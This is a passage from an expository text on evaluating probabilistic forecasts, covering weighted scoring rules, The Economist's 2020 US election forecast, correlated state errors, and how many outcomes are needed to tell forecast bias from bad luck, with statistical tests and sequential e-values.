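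∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The weight now depends on the thresholds x rather than the outcome y, so every day still counts and the score stays proper. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models* (2024) describes a simpler way to get the same result when w is 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. The evaluator moves all forecast probability below the threshold up to the threshold, does the same with any outcome below it, and calculates the ordinary CRPS.

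Suppose a user cares only about temperatures above 24 °C. With the observed 20 °C, A gets a penalty of 0.07 because it gave such heat a 31% probability, while B and C get almost none. If the temperature had been 26 °C, the penalties would have been 1.39 for A and 2.00 for B and C. The score penalises false alarms as well as missed events. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) uses the score for this reason to compare a machine-learned weather ensemble with the European Centre's on extreme temperatures.

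In the simulation, the threshold-weighted CRPS for values above 1.64 restores the right order, with scores of 0.018 for the ideal forecaster, 0.019 for the climatological one and 0.575 for the extremist. The *censored likelihood score*, a weighted logarithmic score, gives the same order. It uses the forecast density when the outcome is in the region of interest, and otherwise only the total forecast probability of an outcome outside that region.

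Lerch and colleagues then tested four economic models on US growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Two forecast each quantity from its own recent values, and the other two use four economic variables together. Each kind has a fixed version and a version in which the relationships and the typical size of shocks change over time. The table gives the average CRPS for forecasts of the current quarter. "Weak" quarters had growth below 0.1% and "high" quarters had inflation above 0.98%, each about a tenth of the record. The weighted columns include every quarter but count only thresholds in those ranges.

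| Model | Growth, all quarters | Growth, weak quarters only | Growth, weighted | Inflation, all quarters | Inflation, high quarters only | Inflation, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, fixed | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.062 | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| One variable, changing | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.052 | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| Four variables, fixed | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.062 | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.026 |
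| Four variables, changing | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.059 | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

Over all quarters, the changing one-variable model was best for both quantities. When the models were judged only on weak quarters, it fell just behind its fixed version, and when they were judged only on high-inflation quarters, it came third. The fixed four-variable model was best on high-inflation quarters, although it was the worst of the four for inflation over all quarters. Selecting quarters by outcome also made every model look better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense. Under the weighted score, the changing one-variable model was again best for both quantities.

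Weighted scores need more data than unweighted ones, because few outcomes fall in an extreme region. Until one does, the forecaster who gives that region the least probability gets the best score, as B and C did above 24 °C. Lerch and colleagues found that this can mislead formal comparisons. When they drew 100 outcomes from a distribution with a heavy upper tail, raising the threshold made tests more likely to favour the forecast whose tail was too light. Even in simulations designed to suit them, weighted scores did not consistently identify the better forecast more often than unweighted ones. They are more useful for measuring performance where the user needs it than for getting more evidence out of a short record.

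Weighted scores can reveal skill that an overall average hides. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* cites earlier work in which a threshold-weighted squared error showed that meteorologists predicted extreme temperatures better than automated guidance did. An evaluator can weight quantiles of the forecast instead of temperatures, but *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes this as generally less useful, because it emphasises parts of the forecast distribution rather than particular outcomes.

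### The Economist's forecast of the 2020 US election

Presidential elections are infrequent, so people inevitably judge the forecasts one at a time. For the 2020 election, Gelman worked with the journalist G. Elliott Morris and the political scientist Merlin Heidemanns on a forecast for *The Economist* that combined polls with economic and political data. In the final version, Joe Biden's expected share of the two-party vote, which excludes votes for minor candidates, was 54.4%, with a 95% interval from 51.6% to 57.1%. He got 52.2%, according to the magazine *Significance*.

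A 95% interval in a normal distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so this one implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. The result was 2.2 points, or 1.57 standard deviations, below the centre. That puts it at about the 6th percentile, almost exactly where 20 °C fell in A. If the forecast was sound, a miss at least this large in either direction should happen in about one election in nine.

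The forecast's defenders could point to its interval for electoral votes, the state-based votes that decide the presidency. The interval ran from 259 to 415, and Biden won 306. Morris said soon after the vote, in the Niskanen Center interview *Interpreting the early results of the 2020 election*, that the result appeared to be inside that range. The forecast had also given Biden a 97% chance of winning, and he won.

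The outcome fell inside the forecast's 95% interval, so it did not refute the forecast, but this is weak evidence that the forecast was good. A forecast centred one standard deviation too high would contain the outcome in its 95% interval 83% of the time, compared with 95% for a sound forecast. The outcome's falling inside the interval therefore favours the sound forecast over the biased one by a factor of only 1.14.

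Gelman did not accept the defence at the time. Writing while officials were still counting votes, he considered the option of calling the forecast fine and the miss bad luck, and said that he didn't "buy that". A large error in a model has a cause in the world, such as Trump's supporters answering polls less often, and forecasters might have anticipated it. He suggested four possible repairs:

- Widen the uncertainty, since future polling errors can be larger than past ones.
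- Shift the forecast towards the Republicans, on the theory that the polls would be wrong in the same direction as in 2016.
- Add information that the model lacked, such as new voter registrations, which favoured the Republicans in several important states.
- Pull every forecast towards an even race, for example by reading 95% as 80%.

Gelman had doubts about the last idea, because it would have given Ronald Reagan only about an 80% chance just before his 1984 landslide. The other three ideas match the explanations other than chance for an off-centre outcome: a wrong spread, a bias and missing information.

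The result alone cannot show whether the forecast should have had a lower centre or a wider spread. Either lowering the centre by 1 point or widening the standard deviation from 1.4 to 2.6 points would have put the result at the 20th percentile. The Bayes factor in favour of the shifted forecast over the original is 2.4, and for the widened one it is 1.3. Both are small, even though the adjustments were chosen with hindsight.

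The case that the 2020 miss was more than bad luck is stronger because it did not depend on that result alone. Gelman (2021), in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*, notes that the 2016 polls gave Clinton 53% of the two-party vote and she got 51%, an error of the same size and direction as in 2020. Shortly before the 2020 vote, *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* asked whether the model was too certain in giving Biden an over 99% chance of winning the popular vote. *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* applied the model to the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections and found that nearly 10% of state results fell outside their 95% intervals.

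These findings point to different repairs. The back-test had errors in both directions, which suggests that the intervals were too narrow, while the repeated overestimate of the Democrats suggests a bias. Gelman and Morris, in *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, say that their forecast failed in part because it allowed for polling errors without correcting them. Widening the intervals allowed for a bias, but they would have preferred to correct it.

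Gelman's later verdicts were milder. In 2021 he wrote that the model had allowed for polling errors of roughly 3 points in either direction, which covered the national error of 2 points. An error of that size was still at the high end of what the team had expected. By 2024, in *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?*, he thought the team had done "a pretty good job" of capturing the uncertainty, and cited the range for electoral votes. Both judgements are reasonable, because the forecast adequately showed that the polls could be wrong but did not predict the direction of the error.

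### Why 50 state results are not 50 tests

The forecast also gave an interval for every state, but the 50 results are not independent tests, because the forecast can miss in the same direction in many states at once. Gelman and Morris found that the state intervals had contained most of the results, but called this "a matter of luck". If Biden had done slightly better everywhere, all 50 results would have been inside their intervals, and if he had done somewhat worse, many would have been outside.

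State forecasts share most of their errors. If pollsters reach too few Trump supporters in Michigan, they probably reach too few in Wisconsin as well. The forecast had Biden at 54% in both states, and he got 51% in both.

Suppose all 50 states' 95% intervals are perfectly calibrated and a national error accounts for three-quarters of the variance of each state's error. Over many elections, an average of 2.5 states will fall outside their intervals, but in any one election the number depends mostly on the national error. When that error is one standard deviation, about one state falls outside. At 1.57 standard deviations, the size of The Economist's national miss, about six do, and at 2.5 standard deviations about 33 do. Nearly all the misses are on the same side. An evaluator who treated the states as independent would call the same calibrated forecaster too cautious after one election and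 badly overconfident after another.

The effect on an average is just as large. If any two of n errors have a correlation of ρ, their average varies as much as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.75, that is only 1.3. The state results are still useful for finding local faults, but they say little more about a national bias than the national result does.

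Gelman's calculations on election night illustrate how much one state's result can change the forecast for the others. The forecast had put Biden at 51.7% in Florida, and the count then stood at 48.2%. Gelman took the thousands of simulated elections behind the forecast and kept only those in which Biden's Florida share was close to 48.2%. This lowered Biden's average national share from 54.4% to 52.5% and his chance of winning the presidency from 97% to 78%. Keeping only the simulations that also matched the known winners of Iowa, Ohio, Texas, Minnesota and New Hampshire changed the figures only to 52.2% and 79%, partly because the Florida result had already made those winners likely.

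Past elections do not solve the problem either. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues point out in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (2020) that state results from ten presidential elections are not 500 independent observations, and that a one-in-20 miss should occur only about once in 80 years.

They also explain why a faulty model can still have good coverage in the states. In September 2020, FiveThirtyEight's 95% interval for Biden's share of the Florida vote ran from 42 to 60%, which they considered implausibly wide. They suspected that its model assumed too weak a correlation between states. Independent errors partly cancel in a national total, so such a model needs very wide state intervals to produce a reasonable national one. Those intervals would contain almost every state result, however wrong the model was about the correlation.

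For the 2024 election, Gelman and a partly new team estimated the correlations between states more carefully and allowed for larger polling errors. They also gave less weight to the economy, according to *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024). But they did not shift the forecast to allow for a repeat of the 2020 polling bias. A study of state polls since 2000 had found that errors in one election tend to recur in the next, but the team assumed pollsters were already trying to correct them.

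## How many outcomes it takes to tell a biased forecast from bad luck

The polls overstated support for the Democrats in 2016 and 2020, and Gelman's team still could not tell whether to expect the same error in 2024. Two misses in the same direction can come from bias or bad luck. If outcomes are independent, a short calculation gives the number of outcomes needed to tell the two apart.

### How the evidence grows

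Measure each outcome in standard deviations from the centre of the ideal forecast, so that the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. A rival states the correct spread but always puts the centre δ standard deviations too high. For an outcome y, the rival's logarithmic score is worse than the ideal forecaster's by

(y − δ)²/2 − y²/2 = δ²/2 − δy.

This lead averages δ²/2 and has a standard deviation of δ. Over n independent outcomes the averages add up and so do the variances, so the total lead has a mean of nδ²/2 and a standard deviation of δ√n. It is positive with probability

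Φ(δ√n/2).

The ideal forecaster's average lead grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, n, while the variation due to luck grows only in proportion to √n. When the bias δ is 0.5, the ideal forecaster has a 60% chance of having the better total score after one outcome, 79% after 10 and 95% after 44. The next table gives the number of outcomes needed for other biases.

| Bias in standard deviations | The same bias for A | Outcomes for a 95% chance of the better total |
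|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 °C | 3 |
| 1 | 2 °C | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1 °C | 44 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 °C | 174 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 °C | 1,083 |

Halving the bias quadruples the number of outcomes needed to detect it. The choice of score matters little here, since detecting a bias of 0.5 with the CRPS would take about 45 outcomes.

The forecast with the better total score may lead by very little. The evaluator needs 85 outcomes to have a 95% chance that they favour the ideal forecast by a Bayes factor of at least 20.

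### Why counting hits takes so much longer

An evaluator can also test for bias without a rival forecast by averaging the forecaster's standardised misses (each miss divided by the stated standard deviation). If nothing is wrong with the forecasts, the average of n misses has a mean of zero and a standard error of 1/√n. At the 5% level, the evaluator flags a bias when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The test's *power* is its probability of detecting a real bias. For 80% power, a bias of δ stated standard deviations must be 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, so δ√n must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. If δ is 0.5, the test needs 32 outcomes.

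The same calculation works for cruder records of the same outcomes.

| What the evaluator records | Approximate number of outcomes for 80% power |
|---|---|
| The standardised miss | 32 |
| Whether the outcome was above or below the centre | 52 |
| Misses of the 90% interval, cold side minus warm side | 71 |
| Whether the 90% interval contained the outcome | 440 |

Coverage doesn't measure the size or direction of a miss. In 100 forecasts, this bias adds 7.6 misses on the cold side but removes 3.4 on the warm side, so the total rises by only 4.2. The smaller the bias, the more nearly the two changes cancel. If the bias is 0.25 instead of 0.5, detecting it from the average miss takes about 126 outcomes, four times as many, but detecting it from coverage takes about 6,500, roughly 15 times as many. Narrower intervals don't help, since detecting the original bias with 50% intervals would take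 about 760 outcomes.

Coverage is much better at detecting a wrong spread. If A's centres are right but the standard deviation should be 3 °C instead of 2 °C, the misses still average zero, so the test that could detect the bias with only 32 outcomes can't detect this error. The coverage of the 90% intervals drops to 73%, which takes about 30 outcomes to detect. A test based on the average squared miss would take about 20.

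Evaluators can do such power calculations for scores too. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) uses them to find the smallest sample a score needs to detect a flawed forecast of several quantities at once. It reports that some scores become less sensitive as the number of quantities grows.

### Testing the difference between two average scores

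In practice neither of two forecasters is ideal, and the evaluator wants to know whether one is better on average. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. For each outcome, the evaluator subtracts one forecaster's score from the other's. If d̄ is the average of the n differences and σ̂ estimates their standard deviation, the test statistic is

t = √n × d̄/σ̂.

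If the forecasters are equally good in the long run and n is large, t approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The test works with any score and does not require the forecast distributions to be normal.

The test requires more than a better total. After 44 outcomes with a bias of 0.5 standard deviations, the ideal forecaster leads 95% of the time, but the lead is significant only 38% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes about 126 outcomes, four times as many as testing the average miss takes. The two forecasters would be equally good if the outcomes were centred halfway between their forecasts, so the test has to detect a displacement of a quarter of a standard deviation instead of a half.

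Lerch and colleagues applied the test to their economic models using 106 quarters of US data. The best model, which forecast each quantity from its own past and allowed for change over time, had a lower average score than its fixed version in all eight comparisons. In seven of them, the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, was at most 0.06. In the eighth, the logarithmic score for growth a year ahead, the averages were 1.02 and 1.12. The p-value there was 0.37, so the difference could still be due to luck, even with 106 quarters of data.

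When one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, using the logarithmic score gives the test close to the greatest possible power. That advantage can disappear when both forecasts are wrong. In one such simulation by Lerch and colleagues, with 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution, the CRPS identified the better forecast more often than the logarithmic score did.

Small differences in skill take far more predictions to detect. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast events, calculates that it would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions to distinguish agents from the market consensus when the differences are as small as those it simulated.

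The test can also go wrong when the scores depend on rare misses. A narrower interval scores better on every day without a miss, so over a short record it can look consistently better. The test could favour a forecaster like C for this reason until misses brought penalties. According to *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026), the real sample size in such comparisons is the number of misses. In its simulation of 250 forecasts at the 1% level, the test favoured the narrower interval in 12% of samples. This distortion lasts as long as misses are few.

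### Outcomes that are not independent

Cold spells last for days, and economic models tend to miss in the same direction for several quarters. Successive score differences then resemble each other, and each new outcome adds less information. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of r, and the correlation fades to r² two steps apart, r³ three steps apart and so on, a long record of n outcomes is worth about

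n × (1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. With r at 0.5, that is a third of the record, so the 44 outcomes become about 132.

Overlapping forecasts have a similar effect. Suppose the error of a five-day forecast is the sum of five equally large, independent daily surprises. Forecasts issued on consecutive days share four of these surprises, so 100 daily forecasts provide about as much evidence of bias as 20 independent ones.

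Diebold and Mariano's test allows for this through σ̂. For forecasts k steps ahead, Lerch and colleagues describe the estimate

σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₖ₋₁),

where γ₀ is the variance of the score differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j steps apart. The sum stops at k − 1 because the errors of ideal forecasts further apart than that share no surprises. In short records the estimate is unreliable. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that it often comes out negative, which is impossible for a variance and leaves the evaluator without a test statistic.

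*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares inflation forecasts, uses a common correction for short records. It multiplies t by

√[(n + 1 − 2k + k(k − 1)/n)/n].

With 40 quarterly forecasts made a year ahead, this correction lowers t by 9%, but no correction can supply missing information. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the test loses power as the dependence increases, and has none beyond a certain point.

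### Checking after every outcome

People rarely wait for a planned number of outcomes before judging a forecast. They check the record after each one and are most likely to announce a result when it looks striking. If two forecasters are equally good and an evaluator applies a 5% test after every outcome, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% within ten outcomes and 37% within a hundred, and it approaches 100% if the checking never stops.

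The Bayes factor avoids this problem. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each outcome by the Bayes factor in favour of the ideal forecast. Under the null hypothesis that the rival's forecasts are correct, these are fair bets, so the expected stake remains 1 after any number of outcomes. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore check the stake after every outcome, stop as soon as it reaches 20, and still have a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

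Statisticians call the multipliers sequential *e-values*. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that this version is Abraham Wald's sequential test without the lower limit for accepting the null hypothesis. A stake of 20 corresponds to a lead of ln 20, or about 3.0, in total logarithmic score.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a formula for the number of outcomes needed, which divides the required lead by the average lead per outcome. For a bias of 0.5, that is 3.0/0.125, or about 24 outcomes on average. The standard deviation is about 20 outcomes, so an unlucky evaluator may wait for 60 or more.

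These figures assume that one of the two forecasters is exactly right. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, drop that assumption. After each outcome, their *confidence sequence* gives a range for the average score difference so far, and with 95% probability all the ranges are correct, however often anyone checks. The main version needs a bounded score, such as the Brier score, but it does not assume that the forecasters' skill or the world stays constant. An earlier sequential test by Henzi and Ziegel uses the null hypothesis that one forecaster is better at every moment, which is less useful because rejecting it shows only that the other was better at some point.

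Choe and Ramdas compared FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Vegas was better on average, and the confidence sequence excluded a tie from about the 10,000th game onward, roughly four seasons in. A few games can give a misleading ranking. From the forecasts they list for the seven games of the 2019 World Series, the average Brier scores (lower is better) work out at 0.295 for Vegas and 0.302 for FiveThirtyEight. An imaginary fan who gave the Washington Nationals a 60 to 80% chance in every game scored 0.274, and a forecast of 50% for every game beat all three with 0.250.

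Overlapping forecasts also cause problems for sequential methods. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that simply multiplying e-values is not valid for forecasts more than one step ahead, and that one of the available corrections severely reduces power.

### Football matches and a prediction tournament

Football offers more outcomes than most fields, and Wheatcroft used it to measure how quickly different scoring rules can identify a perfect forecaster. In the simpler experiment, a coin toss decides which of two sets of probabilities each match follows. The perfect forecaster always states the correct set, and the imperfect forecaster always states the other. The forecaster with the better average score after n matches is the one selected.

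The number of matches needed depends on the score used. Suppose two forecasters both give the home side a 60% chance of winning, but one gives 25% to a draw and 15% to an away win, and the other reverses these. By a normal approximation, a 95% chance of selecting the perfect forecaster takes about 106 matches with the logarithmic or Brier score and about 170 with the ranked probability score. When the home side wins, the logarithmic and Brier scores are the same for both forecasters, but the ranked probability score is better for the one who thought the draw more likely, which adds noise in 60% of matches. For the closely contested pair that Constantinou and Fenton had used to argue for the ranked probability score, the numbers are closer, at about 79 for the logarithmic score, 85 for the ranked probability score and 88 for the Brier score.

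Wheatcroft's other experiment took its probabilities from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 real matches. Each imperfect forecast used the probabilities from another match, chosen so that their average difference from the correct ones stayed below a limit. When the limit was 1 or 2.5 percentage points, the logarithmic score selected the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the ranked probability score. With limits of 5 and 10 points, the logarithmic score was still generally the best, and the other two were about equal. The choice of score therefore makes some difference to the number of matches needed, but ten matches are too few whichever score is used.

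In *Who has the best probabilities?*, the mathematician Niall MacKay works out how much luck affects the result of a football prediction tournament. If every question has a true probability of 50% and a forecaster always says 60%, their Brier score (lower is better) is 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 each time. The error worsens the score by only 0.01 on average, but luck moves it by 0.10 in either direction. The worse forecaster therefore has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400.

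MacKay shows that if two forecasters' forecasts typically differ by D, the difference between their average Brier scores over N questions has a standard deviation of at most D/√N. This limit doesn't depend on the true probabilities, so it can be used for real forecasters, where nobody knows them. When the forecasts differ by about 0.1, a lead of 0.02 after 100 questions is at least two standard deviations and probably reflects skill.

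In 2010, MacKay's lead after 64 matches was 0.002 over a runner-up who had copied bookmakers' odds. By the same rule, and with the same typical difference, a lead that small would become convincing only after 10,000 matches. MacKay concludes that the winners of both tournaments that used the Brier score were probably lucky.

The tournament also had a flaw that more matches would not fix. A proper score rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants the best expected score, and a contestant who wants to finish first may do better by submitting probabilities they don't believe. Near the end, MacKay protected the lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than the ones calculated for those games.

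### Presidential elections

The United States elects a president every four years. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how long it would take to recognise a good forecaster at that rate. They made the task easier than it really is by assuming that elections are independent and that forecasters' skill never changes.

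Their simplest comparison is with a pundit who picks the winner by tossing a coin. They count how many elections it takes for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of calling more winners correctly than the pundit.

| Forecaster's chance of calling the winner | Elections | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

FiveThirtyEight had called three of the previous four winners, which corresponds to the 75% row.

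Next they compared forecasters who state probabilities. They assumed that the favourite's true chance is 89% in every election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Biden in 2020, and that a perfect forecaster always gives that figure. The perfect forecaster reliably beats a rival who always says 50% within 28 years, but needs 2,588 years to reliably beat one who always says 85%. It takes that long because the 85% forecaster has the better Brier score whenever favourites have won less than 87% of the time, which can easily happen over a few dozen elections when their true chance is 89%.

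State results reduce the number of elections needed to tell bias from bad luck, but by less than they would if they were independent, because a forecaster's errors within one election are correlated. Even if the correlation between any two states' errors were only 0.2, 50 states would provide less evidence than five independent results.

Grimmer and colleagues used FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model to simulate thousands of years of election results with realistic correlations. Because the model generated the results, its forecast of them was perfect. The researchers then measured how long it would take to distinguish that forecast from four others at the 95% level.

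| Rival forecast | Using the Brier score for states | Using the average error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast | 56 years | 156 years |
| The Cycle | 68 years | 2,612 years |
| The Economist | 84 years | More than 4,000 years |
| PredictIt | 88 years | 176 years |

The table shows how much the number of outcomes needed depends on the measure. It does not rank the real forecasts, since nobody knows whether FiveThirtyEight's model was right. The real record is just as inconclusive. From 2008 to 2020, forecasts based on polls missed the two-party vote by 0.9 points on average, and forecasts based on the economy and similar "fundamentals" missed by 1.0.

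Gelman replied in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* that there are indeed too few elections to choose between reasonable forecasts, but that the claim about coin-tossing was an overstatement. Forecasters predict the margin as well as the winner, and nobody who had seen a forecast would have treated the 1984 landslide as a toss-up. Grimmer and colleagues, still counting only winners, answered that an 85% forecaster who started in 1980 would not be clearly ahead of a coin-tosser until 2028, and would take even longer to get ahead of a pundit who could recognise an obvious landslide.

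Knowing the margin as well as the winner helps more when the forecast had a clear favourite. Suppose the forecast for the vote share is normal, and an evaluator is looking for a small bias. If the forecast was for an even race, knowing only who won provides 64% as much information as knowing the vote share. This falls to 13% if the favourite was two standard deviations ahead, with a 98% chance of winning, and to 1.5% at three standard deviations. Gelman and colleagues make the same point about methods that predict only winners. Landslides are too easy to predict to be a useful test of such a method, and picking the winner of a near tie deserves no more credit than predicting a coin toss.

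When forecasts are judged on vote shares, Gelman is right about uninformed pundits. Such a pundit might know only that a party's share varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, while an ideal forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. After three elections, or 12 years, the forecaster has about a 96% chance of having the better total logarithmic score.

But even with vote shares, it takes too many elections to tell which of two serious forecasters is better. If both state a standard deviation of 2 points, their centres always differ by 1 point, and one of them is ideal, the other's bias is half a standard deviation. The ideal forecaster would need 44 outcomes to have a 95% chance of the better total score, which would take 176 years at one election every four years. By then the parties and the polls would have changed, and probably the forecasting methods too.

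### What to do when events are rare

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends simulating beforehand how often a score would distinguish between two forecasts, given the number of events likely to occur. If it would hardly ever do so, the evaluator needs other evidence.

One option is to score related quantities that produce more outcomes, such as vote shares or congressional elections. For a forecaster of extreme heat, these could be temperatures on ordinary warm days. But skill may not carry over. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that success in forecasting sports or congressional races is good evidence of skill in forecasting presidential elections, which pose problems of their own. Similarly, a temperature forecast can be well calibrated at 24 °C but poorly calibrated at 38 °C.

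Another approach is to test the parts of a forecast separately. G. Elliott Morris, by then at FiveThirtyEight, suggested to Gelman that the polls limit how accurate a forecast can be, and there are far more polls to test than presidential elections. Forecasters can also check whether the parts are plausible before anyone votes. In September 2020, FiveThirtyEight's model implied that if Trump won California, he would still have a 30% chance of losing the presidency. Gelman and colleagues thought this absurd, because Trump was very unlikely to win such a Democratic state without a national landslide. When they investigated why their own model gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, they found errors in the code, but fixing them lowered the figure only to 98%.

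Such checks depend on the evaluator's sense of what is plausible, which may be wrong. Testing the parts separately also reveals little about how they combine, including how strongly the states' errors are correlated.

The evaluator can also run the method on past cases, which produces a record immediately, though often a short one. Gelman and colleagues consider ten independent events, each with a forecast probability of 70%. The share that happens has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so anything from about 50% to 90% is consistent with calibration. Large counts can also be misleading. FiveThirtyEight once published a calibration check based on hundreds of thousands of forecasts, but these included daily updates for the same races, in only a few election years.

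Past cases have another weakness, which adding more of them would not fix. The method's builders usually know how those cases turned out and may have chosen its variables and spread to fit them. The data may also be better than any forecaster had at the time, because statistical agencies revise growth and inflation figures long after first publishing them. Lerch and colleagues therefore gave each economic model only the figures available in the quarter when it would have made its forecast. *Forecasting in the Fog* runs its inflation models on both the original and the revised figures and tests whether the errors differ. Neither precaution removes the builders' hindsight, which only forecasts published before the outcome can rule out.
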